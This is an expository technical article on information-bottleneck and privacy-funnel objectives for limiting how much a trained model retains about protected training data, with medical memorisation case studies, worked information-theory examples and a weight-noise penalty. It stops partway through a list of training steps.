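# Information-bottleneck objectives for limiting what a trained model retains about private data

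## What a trained model keeps from its data and how to measure it

Information-bottleneck objectives for privacy are rules for training a machine-learning model to do its job while revealing as little as possible about chosen parts of its training data. Their measure of what the model reveals comes from information theory, the branch of mathematics that quantifies communication in bits. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. A large language model has billions of weights, and after training they hold everything the model retains from its data.

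A study of hospital records shows why people might want such a rule. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-Instruct, a general language model with eight billion weights. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a narrower set of examples, here 10,000 real inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. Each record paired the history of a patient's illness and some laboratory results with a list of diagnoses for the model to produce. On patients outside the training set, fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the model's first-ranked diagnosis from 48.6% to 54.8%. The researchers then checked the tuned model's outputs for the 10,000 training records against the original notes and found 3,192 pieces of protected health information, the identifying details that US health-privacy rules cover, including 2,212 dates and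 ages and 901 names.

Those 901 names include people who are not patients. The example the paper prints, with a made-up name, is a doctor's signature on a scan report. There is also no matching count for the untuned model, which would surely have got some ages right by luck. Copied text is firmer evidence. Given the first 50 tokens (word fragments) of a training text, the tuned model reproduced 30 consecutive tokens of the original for 2.29% of the texts, while the untuned model never did.

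Training minimises a loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs get worse. For language models, the loss on an example is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct text. The training loss is the average over the training set. The population loss, which matters in use, is the expected loss on new examples from the same source, and neither loss includes a term for privacy.

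In a second hospital case, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026, *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*) fine-tuned models on 26,306 German discharge summaries from a Munich university hospital to write follow-up plans. Personal names appeared only in the input text, never in the plans the models learned to write. The clinical content is therefore the useful data, D_u, which the model needs for its task. The names are the protected data, D_p, about which the weights should reveal as little as possible.

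Private information is seldom easy to separate from information a model needs. When Li and colleagues read 200 of their model's outputs by hand, they found 98 sensitive items outside the standard list of identifiers, including 19 histories of substance use or similar histories. A diagnostic model should take a history of alcohol abuse into account, but the patient may want it hidden, and deleting names from the notes does not remove it.

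### Attacks by query and attacks on the weights

Two kinds of attack turn stored data into a privacy breach. In data extraction, the attacker gets the model to output training text. Szep and colleagues use a strict test in which they feed the model the words that come just before a name in a real training document, and count the name as extractable if the model gives it the highest probability of any continuation. In membership inference, the attacker already has a record, or a description of a person, and guesses whether it was in the training set. This can do harm even if the model outputs no training text. If a hospital trained a model only on reports of bone tumours, for example, membership reveals the diagnosis. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) tests whether an adversary can tell that a particular patient's reports were used in fine-tuning.

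What an attacker already knows matters a good deal when measuring leakage. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) points out that realistic adversaries often lack the patient's notes and have only a few details, such as demographics, medications, appointment data or a doctor's name. It therefore tests models at several levels of prior knowledge. It also scores verbatim extraction separately from the disclosure of sensitive diagnoses, because matching text may be boilerplate common to many patients' notes.

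The attacker's access to the model also matters. Szep and colleagues assume a black-box attacker, who can only send inputs and read outputs but has partial access to the fine-tuning data. A white-box attacker has the weights, and so can run every query the black-box attacker can without rate limits or output filters, read the model's internal activations, and compute how the loss responds to each weight. This is the relevant attacker for any openly released model. Harutyunyan's 2023 dissertation, *On Information Captured by Neural Networks*, cites successful membership inference with both kinds of access.

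Attack results are an imperfect measure of what a model retains. Before fine-tuning, the smallest Llama model in the Munich study completed 25 names correctly when given the preceding text and the name's first letter. Afterwards it completed 91, but each total included only 15 distinct names. A larger Llama model, with eight billion weights, fell from 83 correct completions to 48. The untuned models had never seen these private notes, so their correct completions were guesses from context and general familiarity with German names. An attack count mixes such guesses with memory. It is also only a lower bound, since a better attack may find more. A measure of retention should count only what the weights add to a guess, and it should hold for every attack.

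### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Information theory supplies such a measure, and coins are enough to define it. The entropy of a random quantity X is the average uncertainty about its value,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.469 bits, because its outcome is mostly predictable. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

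The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)).

The divergence is zero only when P and Q agree. It is 0.531 bits when P is the 90% coin and Q is the fair coin, but 0.737 bits when they are swapped, so it is not symmetric as an ordinary distance would be. If P is a fair coin and Q is a two-headed one, the divergence is infinite, because P allows an outcome that Q rules out. This also happens with real models.

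Mutual information, I(X;Y), is the average reduction in uncertainty about X from learning Y, or H(X) minus the entropy that remains once Y is known. Suppose a fair coin is tossed out of sight and a witness reports the result correctly 90% of the time. The report reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.469, so it carries 0.531 bits. This matches the KL figure from the last paragraph because mutual information is the average KL divergence between what one believes about X after seeing Y and what one believed before. A report from a witness who guesses at random carries zero bits, however often the guesses happen to be right, which is the correction needed for the Munich names.

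Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z), measures how much X and Y reveal about each other to someone who already knows Z. It can be larger than I(X;Y). Suppose you toss two fair coins, A and B, and write down only whether they match. The note alone gives no information about A, so I(A;note) = 0. Someone who has seen B can work out A exactly from the note, so I(A;note|B) = 1 bit. Similarly, weights that have zero mutual information with a patient's secret can still reveal it to an attacker who already knows some other fact.

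### Training as a noisy channel

Applying these definitions to a model requires treating its data and weights as random quantities. *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) treats a learning algorithm as a communication channel from a dataset D, drawn at random from some source, to weights W. Training can add its own randomness, such as the starting point and the order of the examples, so the algorithm is a conditional distribution P(W|D). I(W;D) is the number of bits that pass through the channel, and a small value limits how much the model can memorise. Xu and Raginsky studied overfitting rather than privacy, and proved that the expected gap between population loss and training loss is at most √(2σ²·I(W;D)/n), where n is the number of training examples, information is in nats, and σ is a constant that describes how widely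 the loss varies. For a loss between 0 and 1, σ is at most ½, so 10,000 records and 200 nats of information allow an expected gap of no more than 0.1.

For privacy, the result that matters most is the data-processing inequality. Suppose somebody computes a result V from the weights by any method, adding fresh randomness if they like but with no other access to the data. Then

I(D;V) ≤ I(D;W).

No analysis of the weights W can extract more information about the training data D than the weights contain. For example, if a witness reports a fair coin flip correctly 90% of the time, the report carries 0.531 bits about the flip. If a second person relays that report with the same accuracy, the relayed report is correct 82% of the time and carries 0.320 bits, and no further processing of it can recover the difference. A model's answers to queries are computed from its weights, as is the output of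 any attack on them, including attacks not yet invented, so a bound on I(W;D) covers both black-box and white-box attackers.

The names D_p are part of the dataset D, so I(W;D_p) ≤ I(W;D), and a cap on the total information in the weights W also caps leakage about any part of the data. A cap on leakage about names does not limit the total, since the weights may hold a great deal of clinical knowledge and hardly any names. A bound on I(D_p;W) also doesn't cover an attacker who has related knowledge K. For example, learning whether two independent fair coins match reveals nothing about either coin alone, but it reveals one coin to someone who knows the other. Protection against such an attacker requires a bound on I(D_p;W|K).

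### One finished model is one set of numbers

All this assumes that W is random, but a downloaded model's weights are fixed. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) stress in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* that the standard measures degenerate once training is over. Given the dataset and the training run, W has only one possible value. Its entropy and its mutual information with any other variable are then zero because nothing is left uncertain, even if the model can reproduce a patient's file.

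Measuring what the weights W retain about the training dataset D requires specifying what other datasets could have been used, usually as a probability distribution over possible datasets. Achille and colleagues show that Shannon's mutual information I(W;D) then equals the average KL divergence between the weights' distribution after training on one dataset and their distribution averaged over all datasets. But the distribution over datasets is generally unknown, because a developer has only one dataset.

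Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a string, measures the information in a single string without using probability. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) uses it to define mutual information between individual strings and proves a counterpart of the data-processing inequality, under which no algorithm can reliably create a string that has high mutual information with a given one. This is mostly of theoretical use to a privacy engineer because Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed in general, and Achille and colleagues set it aside for modern networks for that reason.

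A second difficulty is that, once we choose a distribution over datasets, the mutual information between the data and the trained model can be infinite. This can happen when the data are real numbers and training is deterministic. A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has infinitely many binary digits, each worth one bit, so any output that determines the number carries infinite information about it. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves the general case for continuous functions of continuous inputs by dividing the range into ever finer cells and showing that the mutual information computed over them grows without bound. Even simple algorithms can have this problem. Steinke and Zakynthinou's *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) cites one that only outputs the mean of Gaussian data and has unbounded mutual information.

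Computers round their numbers, which makes the figure finite but still too large to be useful. Eight billion weights at 16 bits each can hold at most 128 billion bits. Spread over 10,000 patient records, that is 1.6 megabytes per record, far more than a clinical note contains, so this limit does not rule out the model storing every note in full.

Adding noise to the weights is a practical way to measure how much they reveal about one training record. Harutyunyan compares the model trained with the record to the model trained without it. With a fixed random seed, each model is a single point in weight space, and the KL divergence between two different points is infinite. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight of both models makes the divergence d²/(2σ²) nats, where d is the distance between the two sets of weights. A record that moves the weights by exactly σ gives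 a divergence of half a nat, or 0.72 bits, and halving σ raises it to 2 nats. The result depends on the σ the analyst picks and describes the noisy weights, so it limits what an attacker can learn only if those are the weights released.

Steinke and Zakynthinou instead start with twice as many records as training needs, arrange them in pairs, and toss a fair coin for each pair to decide which record goes into the training set. Their conditional mutual information is the number of bits that the weights reveal about the coin tosses to somebody who can see all the records. It can never exceed one bit per training record, so it is always finite. I(W;D) measures how much of the data one could reconstruct from the weights with no prompt, so it corresponds to extraction. The conditional version measures how well one can recognise the training records among decoys, which is a mathematical form of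 membership inference. Because of the cap, it doesn't measure how much of each record's contents the model reveals. A model that recites ten patients' files in full, and reveals nothing about the other 9,990, scores 10 bits out of a possible 10,000.

The objective is to find a training procedure whose weights carry the fewest bits about the protected data while its expected loss stays below a level the task can tolerate. Without the limit on loss, a procedure could satisfy the objective by ignoring its data and always returning the same weights, which would leak nothing but also learn nothing. Requiring only low loss, without minimizing the bits, is ordinary training. In Munich, ordinary training gave better follow-up plans, but the smallest Llama model also completed 91 names correctly.

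## The information bottleneck and the privacy funnel

The aim of carrying few protected bits at a tolerable loss comes from two problems about publishing data, neither of which involves model weights. In both, a publisher holds a source X, such as a patient's record, and releases a noisy version of it, T. The publisher chooses only the release rule, which gives the probability of each output T for each value of X. The rule depends only on X, so someone who already knows X learns nothing from T about anything else.

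Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, wanted a compressed T that still predicts some target Y. Their information bottleneck is the problem

maximise I(T;Y) subject to I(T;X) ≤ R,

where R is a budget of bits about the source. One early use was to group English words by meaning. T is then a word's group, and the budget keeps the grouping coarse.

Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, had a different publisher in mind. A user wants to share X with an analyst in return for some service, but X is correlated with a secret S. The analyst is a legitimate recipient and also the potential attacker, because the T that supports the service also supports guesses about S. The privacy funnel is the problem

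minimise I(T;S) subject to I(T;X) ≥ r,

where r is the amount about X that the user must disclose.

The bottleneck limits information about X while preserving information about a correlated variable, and the funnel does the opposite. *Bottleneck Problems* (Asoodeh and Calmon, 2020) puts both on one graph, using the same correlated variable S for each. Every possible release rule is a point, with I(T;X) on the horizontal axis and I(T;S) on the vertical axis, and the points fill a convex region. The region's upper edge is the solution to the bottleneck with S as the target, and its lower edge is the solution to the funnel with S as the secret. The edges meet at the origin, where T is a constant, and again where T discloses X in full. Between these two points, the best rule for compressing X while predicting S is the worst for hiding S among rules with the same I(T;X).

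### Log-loss and the attacker's gain

Makhdoumi and colleagues give a reason for choosing mutual information over the many other measures of leakage. Their attacker states a probability distribution q over the possible secrets and incurs a loss of −log q(s), where s is the true secret. This is log-loss, which language models minimise in training. Before seeing T, the attacker's expected loss is H(S) + KL(p‖q), where p is the real distribution of the secret, so the best choice is q = p, with an expected loss of H(S). After seeing T, the lowest achievable expected loss is the remaining entropy, H(S|T). Releasing T therefore reduces the attacker's lowest expected loss by H(S) − H(S|T), which is I(S;T).

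Log-loss also explains the disclosure requirement. If the analyst reconstructs X from T under log-loss, the lowest expected loss is H(X|T). Capping that loss at D is the same as requiring I(T;X) ≥ H(X) − D, so r sets a minimum reconstruction quality.

Real attackers mostly care about something other than log-loss, such as how often they guess right. For these cases Makhdoumi and colleagues prove a general bound. If the attacker's cost always lies between −L and L, the average gain from seeing T is at most

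2√2 · L · √I(S;T), with I in nats.

The proof compares the attacker's beliefs before and after the release. The attacker's gain from a better-informed strategy is at most a multiple of the distance between the two. Pinsker's inequality bounds that distance by the square root of a KL divergence, and the average of this divergence over all releases is I(S;T).

To apply the bound to guessing, we can set the attacker's loss to −½ for a right answer and +½ for a wrong one. Then L = ½, and the success rate can rise by at most √(2I). For example, if the secret is a fair coin flip and the release leaks 0.01 bits (0.0069 nats), the bound lets the success rate rise from 50% to 62%. The true maximum is about 56%, so the bound overstates the possible gain by a factor of two. At 0.18 bits, the bound allows a 100% success rate and no longer limits the attacker. Because the bound grows with the square root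 of the leakage, halving the permitted gain requires cutting the leakage to a quarter.

Asoodeh and Calmon are less satisfied with mutual information. They argue that its interpretation is clearest when there are many independent samples, while a privacy threat often concerns a single release. For that case they prefer measures tied directly to the probability of a correct guess or the error of an estimate, which are also easier to estimate from data. Others find the log-loss argument more convincing. Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai (2020), in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems*, cite a proof that, under a natural data-processing condition, mutual information is the only measure of how much side information reduces prediction risk. They call this a partial explanation for its use. For an engineer, mutual information is useful because a single number limits every bounded attack, even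 if the limit is loose for each one.

### Two bits that agree 80% of the time

Suppose X records whether a patient takes a certain drug and S whether the patient has a condition they wish to hide. Each is a fair coin flip on its own, but the two agree 80% of the time. Publishing X unchanged discloses one useful bit, but it also leaks 1 − h(0.2) ≈ 0.278 bits about S, where h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. An attacker who guesses S = X is right 80% of the time.

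The publisher can add noise in at least two ways. One is to flip X at random with probability q before publishing it. The published bit then disagrees with S with probability 0.2 + 0.6q, which gives

I(T;X) = 1 − h(q) and I(T;S) = 1 − h(0.2 + 0.6q).

The other option is to publish X truthfully with probability r and a blank otherwise. A blank carries no information, so I(T;X) = r and I(T;S) = 0.278r.

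| Useful bits disclosed | Flip probability needed | Leakage when flipping | Leakage when blanking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 0% | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| 0.714 | 5% | 0.222 | 0.198 |
| 0.500 | 11% | 0.164 | 0.139 |
| 0.278 | 20% | 0.096 | 0.077 |
| 0.119 | 30% | 0.042 | 0.033 |

Blanking is better in every row that involves noise, and Asoodeh and Calmon's formulas show that no rule based on X alone can beat it. Flipping solves the bottleneck for this pair of bits, as Zaidi and colleagues also show, so it leaks the most that any rule can at each level of disclosure. This is because a flip makes every published bit a weak clue about X, and 36% of the information in a very weak clue about X is also information about S, compared with 27.8% for a certain clue.

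Something similar happens with the noise that engineers use most. Asoodeh and Calmon treat the case where X and S are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ and the publisher adds Gaussian noise to X. If the release discloses r nats about X, it leaks

½ ln [1 / (1 − ρ²(1 − e^(−2r)))]

nats about S. Their formula for the Gaussian bottleneck, where the aim is to inform about S as much as possible, comes to the same expression. With ρ = 0.8, a release that discloses one bit about X leaks 0.47 bits about S, and no other one-bit release leaks more. Gaussian noise does protect S, since more of it always means less leakage. It is just a poor bargain when the publisher counts utility as bits about X.

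The funnel treats all information about X as equally valuable, even when some of it is useless. Suppose X is a blood-sugar reading to eight decimal places, and the publisher releases only the last four. These digits carry about 13 bits about X and almost none about any diagnosis, so the release does well on the funnel objective but is no use to anyone. A sensible objective also needs to specify which information the recipient can use.

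### From released data to trained weights

To apply all this to training, let the training set D play the part of the source X and the weights W the part of the release T. The secret becomes the protected data, D_p, and the target becomes the useful data, D_u. The objective is then

minimise I(W;D_p) subject to I(W;D_u) ≥ r.

This objective combines the funnel's secret with the bottleneck's separate target. A common variant replaces the requirement on I(W;D_u) with a limit on the expected task loss. The variant is usually better because I(W;D_u) counts memorised details of the useful records as well as the skill the model should learn from them. A network that stored clinical notes word for word would have a large I(W;D_u) even if it gave bad advice to new patients.

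Training also differs from the funnel in that a training algorithm usually sees the protected data as well as X, while the funnel's publisher sees only X. Seeing both can help. In the two-bit example, a publisher that sees both bits can publish X whenever they disagree. When they agree, it can publish X a quarter of the time and a blank otherwise. This rule discloses X for 40% of patients, and S matches X for exactly half of those patients, so the published bits carry no information about S. The blanks carry none either. The rule discloses 0.4 useful bits with zero leakage, whereas the best rule based on X alone leaks 0.111 bits for the same disclosure.

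However, the rule produces a blank only when the two bits agree, so an attacker who already knows X and sees a blank knows the secret S for certain. This attacker learns an average of 0.322 bits about S from the release. If the publisher had looked at X alone, the attacker would have learned nothing from it.

The chain rule for mutual information, which splits the information about a pair into two steps, puts this in general terms:

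I(W;D_p,D_u) = I(W;D_u) + I(W;D_p|D_u)
= I(W;D_p) + I(W;D_u|D_p).

I(W;D_p) measures leakage to an attacker without the useful data, and I(W;D_p|D_u) measures leakage to an attacker who has it. If D_p and D_u are independent, I(W;D_p|D_u) is at least as large as I(W;D_p), so a limit on it covers both attackers. If they are correlated, either term can be larger. In the two-bit example, blanking at a rate of 0.4 gives I(W;D_p) = 0.111 bits and I(W;D_p|D_u) = 0, while the rule that looks at both bits gives 0 and 0.322 bits.

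A developer therefore has to choose between minimising I(W;D_p) and minimising the conditional leakage, I(W;D_p|D_u). Suppose a hospital wants to hide histories of alcohol abuse but needs its model to learn from liver tests, which are correlated with them. If it deletes the histories and trains on the tests alone, the conditional leakage is zero, because the weights depend only on the tests. But a model that memorises a patient's tests still reveals a good deal about that patient's drinking. I(W;D_p) includes this leakage, so minimising it would push the training algorithm either to retain less about individual test results or to mask the connection, as the publisher of the two bits did. Masking in turn exposes patients to anyone who holds their test results, such as an insurer.

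I(W;D_p) is the natural target if attackers have little prior knowledge. If they are likely to hold the useful data, the conditional version matters more, and a cautious developer would limit both. But limiting both can be very restrictive. In the two-bit example, no rule can disclose anything about X while keeping both quantities at zero.

How much leakage does usefulness force? For the original funnel there is a short answer, which Bruno and Vaccaro (2026), in *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard*, prove and then put to a surprising use. Because T depends on S only through X, adding S to X tells nobody anything more about T, so I(X;T) = I(X,S;T). By the chain rule,

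I(X;T) = I(S;T) + I(X;T|S).

The last term cannot exceed the uncertainty about X that remains once S is known, H(X|S). It follows that

I(S;T) ≥ I(X;T) − H(X|S),

with equality exactly when S and T together determine X.

For the two bits, H(X|S) is h(0.2) = 0.722 bits. The lower bound on leakage under full disclosure is therefore 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits, which equals the actual leakage. At half a bit of disclosure, the bound is negative and so uninformative, although the best rule based on X alone still leaks 0.139 bits.

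The bound carries over to weights even if training sees both parts of the data. In that case I(W;D_u) is at most I(W;D_u,D_p), and the remaining steps are the same, so

I(W;D_p) ≥ I(W;D_u) − H(D_u|D_p).

If the protected data are patients' names and the useful data are their clinical notes, knowing the names leaves nearly all the uncertainty about the notes, so the bound does not require any leakage. At the other extreme, a developer may declare whole records protected and still want the model to retain something from them. Then H(D_u|D_p) is zero, and every bit of information the weights hold about the useful data is also information about the protected data.

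### Releases that leak nothing

A publisher who sees only X can sometimes also reach zero leakage, which is called perfect privacy. Suppose X is one of three equally common age bands, and the secret is whether a patient has a condition that affects 20% of the young, 50% of the middle-aged and 80% of the old. The publisher releases only whether the patient is middle-aged. If the patient is, the chance of the condition is 50%. If not, the patient is equally likely to be young or old, so the chance is still 50%. The release discloses 0.918 of the 1.585 bits in X and leaks nothing about the condition.

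The trick works because the release shifts the probabilities of the three bands without changing the average rate of the condition. When the probability of middle age rises, those of youth and old age fall by equal amounts. Such a shift is possible only if the distributions of S for the different values of X are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted combination of them cancels out. Asoodeh and Calmon note that this is always so when X has more possible values than S. If X is binary, it is so only when X and S are independent, which is why a publisher who sees only the drug bit can disclose nothing about it safely.

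A release with zero leakage is of little use if it is also uninformative about the target. *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar, August 2026) maximises I(T;Y) subject to I(T;S) = 0 and a rate limit, I(T;X) ≤ R. A useful solution needs a shift in the probabilities of X that changes the distribution of Y but not that of S. In the age example, the only shifts that hide the secret move probability between the middle band and the two outer bands, split equally between the outer two. If Y is the use of a service that 70% of the middle-aged and 10% of everyone else need, the release can still be informative about Y. If Y is a second illness that affects 10%, 50% and 90% of the three bands, every release that hides the secret is useless for predicting it.

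When the rate limit is above a critical value, it does not affect the best achievable utility, and the problem reduces to a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Below that value, Zhong and colleagues use an iterative method that splits the problem into simpler pieces and solves them in turn. They prove that, under certain conditions, the method converges to a solution that satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, but this does not guarantee that the solution is the best one.

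All of this assumes that the publisher knows the probabilities. If the condition really affects 70% of the old rather than 80%, the middle-aged release leaks a little under 0.002 bits instead of zero. An error of this size does little harm, but nobody knows the probabilities for a training set nearly this precisely.

### The difficulty of finding the best rule

Even when the probabilities are known, the best release rule can be hard to find. The funnel minimises a convex function of the release rule, but the requirement I(T;X) ≥ r makes the set of allowed rules non-convex, so a search that moves downhill can get stuck at a rule that is not the best.

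Makhdoumi and colleagues responded with a greedy method that starts by publishing X unchanged, then repeatedly merges the two output values whose merger most reduces I(T;S), as long as I(T;X) stays at or above r. The result is always a deterministic grouping of the values of X, which can leak much more than a randomized output would. In the two-bit example, the only possible merger leaves a constant. For any positive r, the method therefore publishes the drug bit in full and leaks 0.278 bits, even when blanking half the answers would meet the requirement and leak only 0.139 bits.

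Huang and El Gamal (2024), in *An Efficient Difference-of-Convex Solver for Privacy Funnel*, allow random rules. They write the objective as one convex function minus another, replace the subtracted function with a linear approximation, solve the easier problem and repeat. On a small example in which X and the secret each had three values, their solver matched the points that greedy merging reached and found better ones in between. They also adapted it to images of handwritten digits, treating the image as public and the digit as secret. At comparable image quality, an adversary who clustered the released codes recovered the digits less often than with two earlier methods. However, the solver is guaranteed only to converge to a stationary point, where small changes bring no first-order improvement.

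In October 2026 Bruno and Vaccaro proved that both the bottleneck and the funnel are NP-hard. An algorithm that solved every case of either problem in time polynomial in the size of the input could also be used to solve every problem in the class NP in polynomial time. That would mean P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Close approximation is also hard. If X has M possible values, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the minimum leakage in the funnel to within 1/(4M²) bits unless P = NP. For the bottleneck they rule out a larger error, of order 1/M^(1+α) for any fixed α above zero.

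The proof translates CLIQUE, a known hard problem, into a funnel. The problem is to decide whether a network of points joined by edges contains a k-clique, a set of k points that are all joined to one another. For each edge, Bruno and Vaccaro add new points so that the edge belongs to its own clique of k − 1 points. X is a random directed edge of the enlarged network. The secret S either identifies X or narrows it to two edges that cannot lie in the same clique.

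Leakage equals its lower bound, I(X;T) − H(X|S), exactly when S and T together determine X. A release that names a clique containing X achieves this, because it eliminates the wrong candidate. One such rule always names the edge's private clique and discloses log₂ N bits, where N is the number of edges in the original network. If the original network contains a k-clique, another rule can sometimes name that clique instead. A larger clique contains more edges, so naming it narrows X down less, and the rule meets the lower bound while disclosing slightly less than log₂ N bits. If there is no k-clique, Bruno and Vaccaro prove that every release disclosing less than log₂ N bits leaks strictly more than the bound. Computing the minimum leakage at a disclosure level just under log₂ N would therefore determine whether the clique exists. The minimum differs by at least 5/(8M²) bits between the two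 cases, so a close enough approximation would also be sufficient.

This hardness has limited practical importance for someone publishing a table of data. With a thousand possible values of X, the funnel result rules out an error of 0.00000025 bits, and nobody needs such precision. Bruno and Vaccaro leave open whether errors of order 1/M, or a constant error such as 0.01 bits, are also hard to achieve. Worst-case hardness is also weak evidence that typical cases are hard, and both problems have exact solutions for some simple sources, including symmetric pairs of bits. A publisher with a mediocre rule loses some utility but can still calculate how much the rule leaks, and that figure is as good a guarantee as the optimum would give.

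With weights the obstacle is more basic, because X is the entire training set and M is the number of possible training sets. For 10,000 records that each hold a single yes or no, M is 2 to the power of 10,000, which is too many for any algorithm even to list. The probabilities of those training sets are also unknown, so a developer cannot compute I(W;D_p) for a given training procedure, let alone minimise it. Practical methods instead minimise an upper bound on the information in the weights, one that can be computed from a single dataset.

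## Penalising the information in the weights

One computable upper bound on the information in the weights comes from Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*. They began with a fault in the loss that classifiers usually minimise. A classifier gives a probability to each possible label of an input, and its usual loss, cross-entropy, is log-loss on the correct label. Achille and Soatto add this up over the N training examples instead of averaging it. Let x and y stand for all the training inputs and all their labels, and θ for the unknown facts about the source that determine how labels depend on inputs. The expected loss is then

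H(y|x,θ) + I(y;θ|x,W) + KL(p‖f) − I(y;W|x,θ).

H(y|x,θ) is the uncertainty about the labels that would remain even with full knowledge of the source. I(y;θ|x,W) is the information about the source that is in the labels but missing from the weights. KL(p‖f) is the average divergence between the network's predictions, f, and the best predictions possible from its weights, p. The overfitting term, I(y;W|x,θ), is the information about the labels that is in the weights but that the source does not explain, such as which individual patients a doctor misdiagnosed. It is the only term with a minus sign, so training can lower the loss by increasing it.

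The proof takes two steps. The cross-entropy of any predictions equals the entropy that remains under the best predictions plus the KL divergence between the two, so the loss is H(y|x,W) + KL(p‖f). The definition of conditional mutual information then gives

H(y|x,W) = H(y|x,W,θ) + I(y;θ|x,W),
H(y|x,W,θ) = H(y|x,θ) − I(y;W|x,θ),

and substitution produces the four terms.

Suppose the labels of 10,000 patients are fair coin flips. Knowing the source fully still leaves 10,000 bits of uncertainty. A network that gives every label a probability of one half has a loss of 10,000 bits and an overfitting term of zero. If a network instead stores all the labels, its overfitting term cancels the 10,000 bits and its loss is zero. Minimising the loss therefore selects the network that stores the labels, although it predicts new patients' labels no better than the other.

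Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, turned this observation into a bound. Let r be the expected error rate on the training set, k the number of classes and h, as before, the entropy of a biased coin. If all the examples come independently from one source, then

r ≥ [H(Y|X) − I(W;y|x)/N − h(r)] / log₂(k − 1),

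where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about one label given its input. They apply it to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after replacing 80% of the labels with random wrong ones. Each label then has 3.26 bits of uncertainty. If the weights hold none of it, the network must get at least 80% of the training labels wrong, and if they hold one bit per example, at least 40.5%. In their experiment, networks trained with two standard remedies for overfitting, dropout (random noise on each layer's inputs) and weight decay (a pull on the weights towards zero), soon passed 20% accuracy on the corrupted training set. They could do this only by storing wrong labels.

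Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, proves that a network that fits every training label stores exactly N·H(Y|X) bits of label noise, because anyone with the weights and the inputs can read off every label. In an artificial task with 4,096 examples, five such learners each stored about 2,437 bits, yet their error rates on new inputs exceeded the best possible rate by anything from 0.1 to 13.1 percentage points. Accuracy on new patients is therefore no evidence that the weights hold little about the training patients. The most accurate learner was a lookup table of the training labels combined with a majority vote for unfamiliar inputs. Nikolaou describes it as storing the noise without expressing it, but this applies only to new inputs, and an attacker who enters a training patient's record gets the stored label back.

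### A price for each nat

The direct remedy is to add the overfitting term back to the loss, which cancels the benefit of memorising. Achille and Soatto reject this because computing the term is at least as hard as fitting the model. They replace it with a larger quantity, the information that the weights hold about the whole dataset. Since the weights depend on the source only through the dataset,

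I(W;D) = I(W;θ) + I(W;D|θ),

and the overfitting term is at most I(W;D|θ). The weights need I(W;θ) to do their job, and it cannot exceed H(θ), however many examples there are. The memorised part can grow with every example. The penalised loss is

cross-entropy + β · I(W;D).

This objective is an information bottleneck on the weights. With the multiplier β, one nat of information counts as much as β nats of loss. In 1993, Hinton and Van Camp proposed minimising the information in a network's weights, but nobody had an efficient algorithm for it at the time.

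I(W;D) itself is still out of reach, because it compares q(W|D), the distribution of the weights given one dataset, with q(W), their average distribution over all datasets, which nobody knows. Achille and Soatto put a fixed distribution p(W) in place of q(W). This distribution is the prior, and the developer must choose it without looking at the data. The penalty becomes KL(q(W|D)‖p(W)), and its average over datasets is never too small, because

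average of KL(q(W|D)‖p(W)) = I(W;D) + KL(q(W)‖p(W)).

To prove this, write

log [q(W|D)/p(W)] = log [q(W|D)/q(W)] + log [q(W)/p(W)]

and average over datasets and weights. The left side gives the average penalty. The logarithm of q(W|D)/q(W) averages to I(W;D), by definition. The logarithm of q(W)/p(W) depends on W alone, so it averages to KL(q(W)‖p(W)), which cannot be negative. The bound is exact if the prior equals q(W), and a bad prior makes it loose.

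A coin toss illustrates both effects. Suppose the dataset is one toss of a fair coin and the weights are a report that is right 90% of the time, so that I(W;D) = 0.531 bits. With a fair prior, the average penalty is also 0.531 bits. With a prior that gives a report of heads 90% probability, the penalty is zero if the toss was heads and 2.536 bits if it was tails. The average is 1.268 bits, which is 0.531 plus the 0.737 bits of divergence between a fair coin and the prior.

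In this example, a developer whose one dataset happened to be heads would compute a penalty of zero for a channel that leaks half a bit. The inequality holds for the average over datasets, but a developer has only one dataset. Dropping the average, as Achille and Soatto do, is reasonable in a training objective but doesn't certify a limit on the leak.

### Training with a noise level for each weight

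The penalty is finite only if the weights are noisy. Achille and Soatto give each weight two learned numbers, a mean ŵ and a noise level α. The network uses the product of ŵ and a random multiplier with mean 1 and variance e^α − 1, so α = 0.01 corresponds to noise of about 10%. The multiplier is log-normal, meaning that its logarithm has a Gaussian distribution. Their prior is log-uniform: it treats every order of magnitude as equally likely. On a logarithmic scale the weight's distribution is then a Gaussian with variance α and the prior is flat, so the divergence is minus the Gaussian's entropy plus a constant. Summed over the weights,

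KL(q(W|D)‖p(W)) = −½ Σ ln α + C.

Reducing a weight's noise from 10% to 1% divides α by 100 and adds ½ ln 100 = 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits, which is the information in one decimal digit. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015) had used the same prior in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, where they interpret the penalty as a limit on the number of significant digits that each weight stores.

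Training repeats the following steps:

1. Take a small batch of training examples and draw the random multipliers.
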